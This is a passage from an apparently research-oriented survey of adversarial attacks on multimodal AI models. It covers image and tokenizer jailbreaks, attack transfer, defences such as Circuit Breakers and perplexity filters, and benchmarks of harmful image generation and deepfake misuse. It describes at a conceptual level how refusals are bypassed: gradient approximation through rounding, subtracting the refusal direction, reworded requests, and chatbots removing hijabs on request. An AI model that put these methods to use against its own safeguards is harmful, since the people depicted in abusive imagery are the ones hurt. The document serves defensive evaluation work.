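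*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks meant to make chat models produce particular offensive words. The two text attacks tested succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA. Images computed for the attack succeeded every time against LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all of which are adapter-based. The image changes needed for LLaVA were only about a fifth to a third as large as those needed for the others, so models that share a general design can still differ in how easy they are to attack.

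The poor results for text did not show that Vicuna was safe, because the text attacks were weak. Carlini and colleagues built test cases for which they knew a successful text existed, and the better of the two attacks found one in only 11% of cases. They therefore conjectured that stronger text attacks would work on safety-trained models. GCG, a much stronger text attack, appeared the following month and became the usual comparison for image attacks.

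### Getting around the rounding step in Chameleon

Chameleon's rounding step stops ordinary gradients from reaching the pixels, so Rando and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the step smoothly and let gradients through. They tested the attack on the smaller Chameleon with the 80 harmful requests from their baseline test. The text contained each request in full, so the computed image only had to make the model less likely to refuse.

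The imitation has two versions. The vector version turns the tokenizer's unrounded output directly into a vector for the backbone. The code version gives each image code a weight and passes on a blend of the codes' embeddings. Suppose two codes have the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the code version passes on $(1,\,0.1)$, which is close to the $(1,0)$ the backbone would receive from the real tokenizer. The vector version could pass on $(3,-2)$, which no blend of the two codes can produce.

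The table shows attack success rates for images and texts computed separately for each request. The last column covers the Circuit Breakers defence, and its image results were obtained with the imitation still in place.

| Attack | With the imitation in place | Through the real tokenizer | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Image, vector version | 70.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
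| Image, code version | 71.3% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| Text (GCG) | Not applicable | 63.8% | 10.0% |

The 70% and 71% figures describe a modified model, because the imitation replaces the rounding step even while the model answers. Only someone running an altered copy of Chameleon can attack it this way, and that person could more simply subtract the model's refusal direction from its internal vectors. Rando and colleagues did this and got harmful answers to 81.3% of the requests without computing any image.

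For an operator who hosts Chameleon, the results through the real tokenizer are more relevant because they cover an attacker who prepares an image on a downloaded copy and uploads it to the operator's unmodified one. In this case, images from the vector version failed completely, probably because they relied on vectors that the real tokenizer never produces. Images from the code version still worked for nearly half of the requests.

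Rando and colleagues' conclusion that images outperform text depends on the imitation. With it in place, images succeeded on 57 requests and text on 51, but through the real tokenizer the better image attack succeeded on only 38. By the researchers' own estimate, the image attacks needed about 40% as much computation as the text attack.

The study's highest success rate for images, 72.5%, warrants the same caution. The researchers used a single image for all 80 requests. They had computed it on ten other requests with the vector version, and the images that version produced for individual requests never worked through the real tokenizer.

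An attacker can therefore partly overcome rounding. A low success rate from one attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. An assessor who tried only the vector version would have recorded a 0% success rate and might have concluded that rounding protects Chameleon. Rando and colleagues also found that success varied drastically with how they tuned the attack, and they expected better methods to follow.

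The gap between Chameleon's 47.5% attack success rate and LLaVA's 100% doesn't measure the effect of rounding, because the two studies defined success differently and the models differ in refusal training. Carlini and colleagues, who tested LLaVA, counted an attack as successful if a chosen offensive word appeared. Rando and colleagues, who tested Chameleon, used a judge model to decide whether the whole answer was unsafe.

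### Attacking the tokenizer alone

Later attacks got around rounding more easily. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, copied the gradient past the rounding step, just as developers do when they train a tokenizer. They tested whether models would misread a picture when no colour value changed by more than 1% of its range. Average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 4.0% for FuseLIP, an early-fusion model that matches images with text but does not write answers. Accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 10.0% for UniTok-MLLM, which reads images as codes but was built on Llama 2.

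An attacker may need only the tokenizer's weights to make a model misdescribe a picture. Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered pictures so that the tokenizer's encoder gave them nearly the same vectors as some other picture, and UniTok-MLLM then described the other picture. Tokenizer weights are often public because developers reuse one another's tokenizers, so a company can be exposed to this attack even if it keeps its backbone secret. With access to the whole model, the researchers could also make it write a chosen harmful sentence, such as a fraudulent request for money.

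Most of these tests measured whether a model misread a picture, rather than whether it complied with a request it would otherwise refuse. Misreading still matters for safety when an operator relies on the model to recognise dangerous pictures.

#### Why counting changed codes is a poor alarm

Counting how many codes change when the picture changes slightly may not reliably detect such attacks. In one FuseLIP model, even attacks that failed changed about 125 of the 128 codes. Many codes have similar vectors, so replacing a code with a similar one may have little effect on the rest of the model.

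*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of one attack. Both changed nearly all the codes, but one kept pushing the encoder's vectors further after the codes had changed. The paper measures the damage by the AUC of a disease classifier, the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a classifier that read codes from the medical tokenizer MedITok, the AUC was 0.919 without an attack, 0.868 when the vectors moved a short way and 0.239 when they moved far, which means the classifier then usually ranked healthy images above diseased ones.

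The same thing happened in LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images through MedITok and answers in text. On a small set of images, 98% of its answers survived the version of the attack that moved the vectors a short way, and 1% survived the other version. The altered images, which attackers could make without the question or the language model, caused LLaVA-Med to report severe eye disease in a healthy retina and call a malignant growth benign.

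An operator might also turn the codes back into a picture and check that instead. That would not have helped here, because a classifier applied to the rebuilt pictures still had an AUC of 0.923 under the attack that ruined the code-reading classifier. Another attack, which used the correct diagnoses, reduced the AUC on rebuilt pictures to zero but left the code-reading classifier at 0.744. Loughzali and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer needs a separate test for each way a system uses its output.

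### Do the images work on other models?

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can compute an image on a public model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Rando and colleagues found almost no transfer from the smaller Chameleon. Images computed on it never produced an unsafe answer from the larger Chameleon, and on a newer LLaVA they raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 10.0%, or one more request out of 80. Computed text transferred better, with a success rate of 41.3% on LLaVA.

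Images made with the vector version also failed on an unmodified copy of the model they were made for, so their failure on LLaVA is less informative. Images made with the code version give a fairer test, and they did no better on LLaVA.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale, in more than 40 adapter-based models. An image computed against one model always jailbroke that model, about as quickly whether or not its language model had received safety training. But it had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Each image computed against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and none of the others.

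Attacks did transfer between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked one model and tried the image on three others that had started from identical weights but had received extra training data. A judge's score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight closely related models together raised the score on a ninth nearly to its maximum, except for one model whose training had an additional stage. An operator who lightly fine-tunes a public model should therefore assume that attack images computed on the public version may also work on the fine-tuned one.

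#### Why text attacks transfer and image attacks often don't

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that an attack's ability to work on other models depends on whether it changes data that all models share or vectors that only one model uses. Models trained on similar text learn to respond to it in similar ways, so a harmful text can affect many of them. But each model may arrange its internal vectors differently, so an attack on one model's vectors may not work on another.

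They make the point with two networks that give identical outputs. One computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector for the input $x$ and $w$ holds its output weights. The other uses the same internal vectors rotated, with its output weights rotated to match. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal vector, the effects on the two outputs are

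$$w\cdot\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

where $Q$ is the rotation that separates them. If $w=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(1,0)$, the attack changes the attacked network's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, then $Q\delta=(0,1)$ and the other network's output does not change at all. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the transferred effect, as a share of the original, is about

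$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

This is about 1.2% for vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in the smaller Chameleon. The paper acknowledges that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the calculation illustrates the idea but doesn't predict actual transfer rates.

In an adapter-based model, the backbone receives an image as vectors from a connector trained only for that model. Gupta and colleagues found no two models with similar image vectors just after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and computed attack vectors directly at that point, the attacks did transfer between models. They also computed text attacks on pairs of adapter-based models and tried them on 14 others, with success rates ranging from 0 to 100%.

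It is less clear how this explanation applies to early fusion. Image attacks on Chameleon failed to transfer even between two sizes of the model, although it receives images as tokens, much as it receives text, and text attacks do transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two sizes also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but they tested only adapter-based models.

An attack image's failure to transfer between models is a poor safeguard. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they were not claiming transferable attacks are impossible, and Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that an image computed on a single model can work on other models and for many different requests.

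### Defences that act on internal vectors

Circuit Breakers, the defence in the table of Chameleon results, changes the model's weights to divert internal vectors that lead towards harmful output before the model produces that output. Rando and colleagues trained it on text alone and then computed new attack images against the defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones. Images made for a single request succeeded for between 0% and 3.8% of requests, and images meant to work on every request succeeded for up to 10%.

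This is encouraging because text-only safety examples had done little for LLaVA, which still answered most harmful requests that came with an image. The two experiments differ in both the kind of training and the model's design, so either could explain the contrast. Testing Circuit Breakers and ordinary refusal examples on each of the two models would help separate these explanations.

Rando and colleagues report that the defence also often made Chameleon produce gibberish. The judge sometimes misclassified this as a successful attack, so they did not count answers with many special characters as successes. Against the images with a 0% success rate, the defended model refused 66.2% of requests, so about a third of its answers were neither unsafe nor refusals.

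A cheaper defence, which looks for strange inputs, works badly against these images. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a sequence:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Computed attack text often looks like random characters and usually raises perplexity, so a filter that flags high perplexity can catch it. Chameleon also predicts image tokens, so the same measure applies to images. The attack images had lower perplexity than ordinary photographs, so such a filter would let them through.

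Defenders may also find it harder to locate a model's refusal direction from images than from text. The method that found Chameleon's refusal direction from text requests failed when Rando and colleagues used it on image inputs. A monitor that tracks this direction may therefore have to be built from text examples and then tested separately on images.

#### Retraining the tokenizer

Because many attacks work through the tokenizer, a developer can try to make it more stable. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained only the tokenizer's encoder, without labels, so that an altered picture gave nearly the same vectors as the original. The backbone was unchanged. With mild training, FuseLIP's accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 52.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 77.3% to 74.6%. For UniTok-MLLM, accuracy under attack rose from 10.0% to 45.2%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures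 fell from 66.9% to 62.5%. Stronger training gave a little more protection but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures further.

These gains held against attacks on the complete model as well as on the tokenizer. But the measurements were of accuracy, and the only evidence on harmful output is a few examples in which the retrained model kept describing the picture correctly. No one has tested whether a retrained tokenizer would lower the 47.5% that Rando and colleagues measured on Chameleon.

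The results on medical images are less favourable. Loughzali and colleagues tried six defences, including an adaptation of this retraining, and none fixed every failure. Several stopped working once the attacker computed images to attack the defended system, so a test that only replays attacks made for the undefended model will overstate how much a defence helps.

### Harmless text and images that are harmful together

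An attacker doesn't need gradients if the model fails to interpret an image and its accompanying text together. A photograph of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like are each harmless alone, but together they may suggest that someone is considering suicide. A filter that checks the image and the text separately would pass both.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such cases, with 8,187 pairs of real photographs and short texts. People rated the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe, where borderline content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent. The researchers then asked 17 models to rate the pairs.

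When the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models rated about 90% of the pairs correctly. When the image and the text were each safe and only the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so the weakest models did worse than chance, most likely because they assumed that a safe image and a safe text make a safe pair.

In 34% of the errors on image-text pairs, the model had rated both the image and the text correctly when it saw them separately. These errors come from combining the two, so a better image encoder or text filter would not necessarily fix them. Some of the other errors could come from misreading the image or the text.

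Asking the models to assess the image, the text and the pair step by step helped the weaker ones. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 45.8% to 54.4%, but the two Gemini models changed by about a point. Instructions also affected the trade-off between caution and helpfulness. Gemini 1.5 refused 62.4% of borderline requests and 90.8% of unsafe ones under one set of instructions, but only 10.4% and 53.9% under another. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may do better.

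Palaskar and colleagues mainly measured whether models could recognise a harmful image-text pair, not how often attacks succeeded. A model can misjudge a pair and still refuse it, as Chameleon probably did when it refused nearly every such request in Uni-SafeBench. None of the 17 models they tested is known to be an early-fusion model like Chameleon. Learning text and images together from the start might make them easier to combine, but this benchmark provides no evidence on that.

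An assessor can test whether a model combines the picture and the text by taking a harmful pair and replacing only the picture with an unrelated one, then only the text. A model that recognises the combination should refuse only the original pair.

Tests of attacks that use images to get around refusals need similar controls. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) points out that HADES, a well-known attack, raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 to 40 percentage points but changed both the images and the wording of the requests, so its results can't show how much of the increase came from the images.

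*Unsafe by Reciprocity* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether a unified model's own images can be used to bypass its refusals, and included a version of the attack without images for comparison. On the AdvBench requests, the attack success rate against BAGEL was 47.9% with plain text, 77.1% with reworded text and no image, and 89.6% when the attack included an image BAGEL had generated. Rewording alone accounted for 29 of the 42 percentage points gained, so most of the increase did not depend on BAGEL's ability to generate images.

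## Measuring misuse of generated images and video

An adapter-based model that outputs only text can describe a photograph but can't alter it. Someone who wants to make a deepfake, a convincing fake picture or recording of a real person, has to connect such a model to a separate generator. An any-to-any model that outputs images can itself edit an uploaded photograph, combine it with another one and refine the result over a conversation.

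In October 2026 the Guardian asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so, and Gemini first declined but complied with a reworded request. Claude answered that it has no image-editing feature, which is a limit of the product, and that it wouldn't make such an edit anyway, which reflects its training. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reported that the chatbots did refuse some requests to remove dresses. A few requests can reveal this kind of inconsistency, but measuring how often models fail requires a benchmark.

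### One harmful target, several tasks

Lee and colleagues' UniSAFE has 6,802 cases covering seven combinations of input and output. In four tasks, the model produces an image from text alone, by editing an image, by combining two images, or by following four instructions in a row, each of which changes the previous result. In the other three, it produces text in response to a text request, a request with an image, or an image and text that are harmful together.

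The researchers began with "unsafe triggers", the smallest elements that make a request break a policy. They collected 20 for each of 36 kinds of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed each trigger in an ordinary setting to form a target description, then rewrote it as a case for each task. Human experts filtered the results. In a mild invented example, the target is a picture of a child playing with a lit firework. A user could ask for it in one sentence, ask for a change to a photograph of a child, supply separate photographs of the child and the firework, or build it up in four small edits.

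Lee and colleagues used the same 781 targets for all four picture tasks, so a difference between two of these tasks should come from how the request is divided up. Comparisons between pictures and text lack this control because the three text tasks used a different set of 1,226 targets.

Three models judge each output: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each decides whether the output is harmful and rates its risk as 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless output, 2 for moderate risk or 3 for high risk. If two of the three judges call a picture harmful, it counts as two thirds of a success. The attack success rate averages these values within each kind of harm first, then across kinds and categories:

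$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{S_c}\sum_{s=1}^{S_c}a_{cs}$$

$C$ is the number of broad categories, $S_c$ is the number of kinds of harm in category $c$, and $a_{cs}$ is the average for kind $s$ in that category. A kind of harm with few cases therefore counts as much as one with many cases in the same category.

The judges' average ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of three human annotators. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the cases, judged the outputs and supplied the text answers for one of the tested systems. Good overall agreement with human ratings doesn't rule out some leniency towards its own answers.

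### Results for pictures

The table gives attack success rates for eight of the models. A dash means that the model doesn't support the task.

| Model | Picture from text | Edited picture | Combined pictures | Four-step editing | Text from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% | – |
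| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | – | – | – | 50.3% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 49.8% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 43.1% |

GPT-5 failed about four times as often on pictures as on text. The paper's prose gives GPT-5's failure rate on text tasks as below 5%, but its table gives 5.5% to 12.7%. Both commercial systems were relatively robust against sexual and disturbing content but weaker on violent pictures.

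Lee and colleagues single out combining pictures as a new danger. GPT-5's results support this, since its safety failure rate was 34.8% when combining pictures and 26.4% when making them from text. But Gemini's rate was half a percentage point lower for combined pictures, and the three open models in the table that can combine pictures had far lower rates for that task than for text requests. The open models' lower rates may simply mean that they are bad at combining pictures.

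Editing in four steps raised the rate by about 10 percentage points for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. A filter that checks each instruction separately may pass all four because each looks harmless on its own. The rate fell for the open models, slightly for BAGEL and from 55.8% to 17.4% for OmniGen2. A weak editor may have lost the first change by the time it makes the fourth, and its low score would then reflect limited editing ability rather than safety. An assessor can check this by also running harmless four-step edits and counting how many the model completes.

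The evidence that better image generators are more dangerous is weaker than Lee and colleagues suggest. They report a correlation of 0.53 between image-generation ability and attack success on image tasks across four models. Their text-to-image success rates give roughly that figure, but the averages over all image tasks, which they print beside the ability scores, give about −0.28. Four models are too few to settle the question.

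### Comparing picture and text failures

The commercial rows describe systems made of more than one network. For Gemini, Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write text. The GPT-5 row probably mixes components too, because OpenAI has a separate line of GPT Image models for image generation. The gap between 26.4% and 6.2% could come from differences in the kind of output, the models, safety training, filters or harmful targets.

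BAGEL allows a closer comparison because one released model generates both text and images, though it uses separate weights for images. In UniSAFE, it failed more often on image tasks (66.8%) than on text tasks (54.5%). Peng and colleagues found the reverse in Uni-SafeBench, the benchmark behind the earlier comparison of backbones, with unsafe output for 36.4% of BAGEL's image requests and 48.6% of its text requests. Nexus-GEN had almost the same rate for both in UniSAFE. Whether images or text look more dangerous therefore depends partly on the requests and the judges, and the UniSAFE paper's statement that image tasks are "consistently more vulnerable" is too strong for the open models.

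### Requests for pictures that no model declines in words

Lee and colleagues also counted how often the commercial systems refused at the model level, where the model writes a refusal, and at the system level, where the service returns an error or nothing. On text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals were at the model level, while most of Gemini's were at the system level. When asked to produce an image, both refused only at the system level.

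GPT-5 must have refused many of these requests, because its average risk rating for pictures generated from text was 0.78, and only refusals score below 1. Harmful pictures made up 26.4% of the results and score at least 2 each, so they contribute at least 0.53 to the average. Harmless pictures score at least 1 each, so they can make up at most 25% of the results, which means that at least 48% of the requests were refused.

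The most likely explanation is a set of filters around the image generator, but an outside tester can't be sure, since a component trained to refuse might also return an error without giving a reason. The difference matters to operators because a filter protects only the service that runs it.

The open unified models in Uni-SafeBench have no such service around them, and their recorded refusal rate for pictures was 0.000. BAGEL also scored 0.000 for editing requests, and it is the only one of these models whose published editing results show each measure separately. This fits Peng and colleagues' point about decoupled generation pipelines. In Janus-Pro's drawing mode, for example, a separate output layer predicts only image codes, so the model can't write a refusal even if its backbone has learned to refuse.

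The judge had no refusal label for pictures, which may also have contributed to the zero. Janus-Pro did learn to refuse some drawing requests in the experiment with pictures of feet, so the difficulty isn't a fixed property of unified models. A developer could let the model write a short decision before it enters drawing mode, and train that decision.

A model that never refuses can still respond to a harmful request with a harmless picture if it draws something else. Emu3 refused nothing, yet it was safe on 70.8% of picture requests. BAGEL's results by category suggest how this happens. It was safe on 82.2% of requests involving private information but only 30.0% of those involving physical or mental harm. Peng and colleagues note that the privacy score may reflect an inability to draw recognisable people. If so, a version of BAGEL that was better at drawing people would be less safe even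 with the same safety training.

### Do models recognise their own harmful output?

A model that can't refuse before drawing might still inspect the finished picture. Lee and colleagues tested this by having models judge their own outputs and comparing the verdicts with those of an external judge. Their self-awareness score is the share of cases in which the two agree:

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R(y_j)=S(y_j)]$$

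Here $R(y_j)$ is the external verdict on output $y_j$, $S(y_j)$ is the model's own verdict, and the bracket equals 1 when the two match. Most models scored around 60%, and their outputs had high risk ratings. GPT-5 had the safest outputs but a low self-awareness score.

This is weak evidence of recognition. If the judge rates 60 of a model's 100 pictures harmful, the model can score 60% by calling every picture unsafe. GPT-5's low score is equally hard to interpret, because a model that makes mostly safe outputs and flags many of them out of caution would also score badly. Lee and colleagues did see cases in which a model recognised harm and produced it anyway. To learn whether self-checking could protect users, an assessor would need to measure separately the share of harmful pictures the model catches and the share of harmless ones it flags.

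### Pictures that are harmful because of their use

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the term "functional visual harm" for risk that comes from what a picture helps someone do. A forged medical record, for example, poses this risk even though it contains no blood or nudity. The benchmark's 669 requests cover five functions: helping a person carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, imitating an interface, borrowing an institution's authority, and packaging harmful content persuasively. Five people reviewed each request, and at least four had to agree that its harmful purpose was clear.

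The 11 image generators tested refused 2.45% of the harmful requests on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%. Three judge models also scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it realised the harmful purpose. On a sample of 300 pictures, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 or higher. GPT Image 2 averaged 4.93, and nearly 95% of its pictures scored above 4.

The link between ability and harm is much clearer here than in UniSAFE. The safeguards on Google's original Nano Banana, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro hardly differed, with all three refusing between 2.5% and 3% of requests. But the models that followed requests more accurately made better forgeries. The share of pictures that scored above 4 was 25% for the original, 62% for Nano Banana 2 and 86% for Nano Banana Pro.

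The low refusal rates in FVH-Bench are consistent with GPT-5's frequent refusals in UniSAFE because the two benchmarks test different products and, more importantly, different harms. Developers appear to have aimed their protections at pictures that look offensive, but many of the pictures in FVH-Bench would look like ordinary office documents or posters.

#### Text and picture together

An any-to-any model can also supply instructions and a matching illustration in one answer. *UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 495 text requests for which a picture should make the answer more harmful than text alone, with 403 from an existing benchmark and 92 new ones about disinformation. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

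| Model | Success without an attack | Success with the attack | Average severity with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 97.6% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 89.9% | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 88.9% | 7.0 |
| BAGEL | 44.0% | 80.4% | 7.2 |

Even without an attack, disinformation requests succeeded between 40% and 61% of the time on every model. The attack didn't always raise the success rate, and for sexual content it lowered the rate on GPT-4.1 and BAGEL. All five models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products.

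Luo and colleagues describe their target as a language model that writes a specification for a separate visual decoder. That description fits a text-only assistant connected to an image generator equally well, yet they present the results as a weakness of natively unified models. They chose these requests because of the harm a picture could add, but they scored only the complete answers. Without a score for the text alone, readers can't tell how much harm the picture added.

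*A Safety Report*, a January 2026 comparison of seven frontier models by Ma, Wang and colleagues, likewise treats image generation as a function of separate products. Its image generators are Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, listed alongside language models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Such comparisons can help a buyer choose between products, but they can't isolate the effect of combining language and image generation in one network.

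### Nude images and the judges that count them

Commercial systems have the most protection against sexual images, but attackers can still generate them. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested automated attacks on production image generators from OpenAI and Google. They gave each prompt three attempts and counted it as successful if at least one image broke the rule against female nudity. They withheld the successful prompts.

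| Generator | Success according to the automatic judge | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Even a 3.3% success rate isn't negligible, because someone who wants one picture needs only one prompt that works. The test of GPT-Image-2 was limited to 1,500 pictures, or about 500 prompts, so roughly 16 prompts worked.

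The automatic judge in the table was carefully calibrated, yet it still overstated success by half or more. The judges used in earlier studies did much worse. On pictures from DALL·E 3, the nudity detector NudeNet found only 8% of the images that people had marked as explicit. InternVL2 found 79% of them, but about two thirds of the images it flagged were false positives. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran older attacks with reported success rates of up to about 30%, the confirmed rates fell to nearly zero. In one rerun, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts, whereas the calibrated judge found 3 violating images among 990.

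People also disagree, especially about categories other than nudity, such as whether a red liquid is blood. After correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated success rates for graphic violence were 5% on DALL·E 3, 21% on Nano Banana 2 and 19% on GPT-Image-2. The DALL·E 3 figure comes from a different attacking model, so the comparison between generators is rough.

*Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) is a Swiss news report on researchers who bypassed OpenAI's and Google's nudity filters. Its summary says that newer models may be even more vulnerable. For nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues found the opposite at OpenAI, where GPT-Image-2 failed about a quarter as often as the much older DALL·E 3. The newer model looks worse on graphic violence and on self-harm, where the estimates are about 11% for GPT-Image-2 and 1% for DALL·E 3, though the attacking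 model was again different for DALL·E 3.

Other reports from 2026 describe attacks that took much less effort. The security firm Mindgard found a simple prompt that led ChatGPT to produce sexual and violent images, even though the prompt didn't explicitly ask for them. The same prompt worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The people in the ChatGPT images were AI-generated, but Mindgard had earlier made ChatGPT produce nude deepfakes of real people. After OpenAI said it had fixed this, the researchers showed the BBC a new image made another way, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Reports like these show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the attempts that failed.

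### What changes when separate generators are available

These rates describe what a product will do, but a person who is refused can use another tool. Websites that create fake nudes require no technical skill, and some claim to have sold them since 2018, according to USENIX. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that a single platform hosted nearly 35,000 downloadable tools for making deepfakes of identifiable people, according to ASIS International's *Researchers*. Users had downloaded the tools almost 15 million times since 2022, and 96% of the tools targeted women.

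People can also misuse general-purpose open image editors. The nonprofit AI Forensics found that seven of the nine top image-editing models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face undressed women on request, according to AInauten's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children*, while Gemini and ChatGPT block such requests. Someone whom GPT-5 refuses can download Qwen-Image, an open model that makes pictures but doesn't write answers. It had the highest success rate in UniSAFE for pictures from text, at 73.1%.

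For this kind of abuse, early fusion or a unified design adds little to what a determined person can already do. But an image tool inside a popular chatbot or social network reaches people who would never search for a specialised one. *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, an unsigned article, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days in January 2026, including some 23,000 showing children. Refusals in such a product can prevent a lot of harm even though people can still make the same images elsewhere.

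The case for added risk is stronger when a picture must contain accurate text, fit a specific story or follow a set of instructions. The strongest closed generators scored highest in FVH-Bench, and people rated harmful pictures as more useful for their purpose than equivalent text. Free tools may not yet match that quality. But a good language model can write the prompt for a good separate generator, so the risk comes from combining these abilities, not necessarily from having them in one network.

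An assessor could measure the difference directly. Give comparable groups of testers the same harmful targets and the same amount of time. One group uses the any-to-any model, and the other uses a text-only assistant together with a separate generator. The added risk is

$$U=H_{\text{any}}-H_{\text{separate}}$$

where $H$ is the share of targets that each group achieves, as judged by people. With invented figures of 60% and 55%, the any-to-any model adds 5 percentage points, although a benchmark that tested it alone would report 60%. The time each group needs should be recorded too, since a model may make misuse quicker without making more of it possible. None of the benchmarks discussed here includes this comparison.

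### Video

The same benchmarks score only still images, so evidence on video is scarce. FeedBagel's *Open-Weight AI Video Models Enable Non-Consensual Deepfake Imagery, Study Finds* points to the same kind of abuse with downloadable video models, but it gives no rate for any-to-any systems.

A tester could extend Lee and colleagues' method to video by turning each target into a text request, a request to animate a photograph, an edit to an existing clip and a series of small edits. The series of small edits is especially worth testing on Gemini Omni Flash, which lets users revise a video through conversation, because step-by-step editing produced Gemini's highest failure rate on still images.

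Judging the results would be harder, because each frame of a fake clip of an official taking a bribe might show only two people and an envelope. A judge would need to see the whole sequence, hear any soundtrack and know whether the official is a real person. The problems with counting nude pictures suggest checking such a judge against human viewers before relying on the success rates it produces.

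## Choosing and placing safeguards for images and video

Developers can add safeguards against harmful images at every stage, from choosing the training data to labelling the finished file. The stage determines which models a safeguard suits and whether it still works after someone else downloads the weights.

### Training data

Developers usually start by removing harmful material from the training set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors, and filters that reduce personal information. It gives no figures for how much they remove or how that changes the model's output.

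Developers can filter training data with either design, but those who train from scratch can filter more of it. Meta could in principle filter everything Chameleon's backbone learned from. LLaVA's developers started with CLIP and Vicuna, so they could filter only the examples they added. Filtering those later examples also doesn't preserve refusals. LLaMA-2 lost many of its refusals during image training even though the data was filtered.

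Filtering explicit images out of the training data should also make an image-generating model worse at producing them, and this limit remains when people download the weights. But the model can still combine subjects it learned separately, and someone with the weights can train it on the missing material.

A unified model such as Chameleon learns to interpret and generate images from the same pictures, so filtering out violent photographs could also make it worse at recognising violence. A developer could instead keep these photographs but leave their image codes out of the training error. The model would then be trained to describe the photographs but not to generate them. This would need testing, since what the model learns from interpreting the photographs might still help it generate such images.

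### Withholding an output

Meta trained Chameleon to generate images but publicly released the weights of a version that produces only text. Outside developers then restored image output with further training.

The same restriction works much better on a hosted model. Before each prediction, the operator can set the probability of every image code to zero, which stops the model from generating images without removing its ability to do so. A user who can only send requests can't change that setting.

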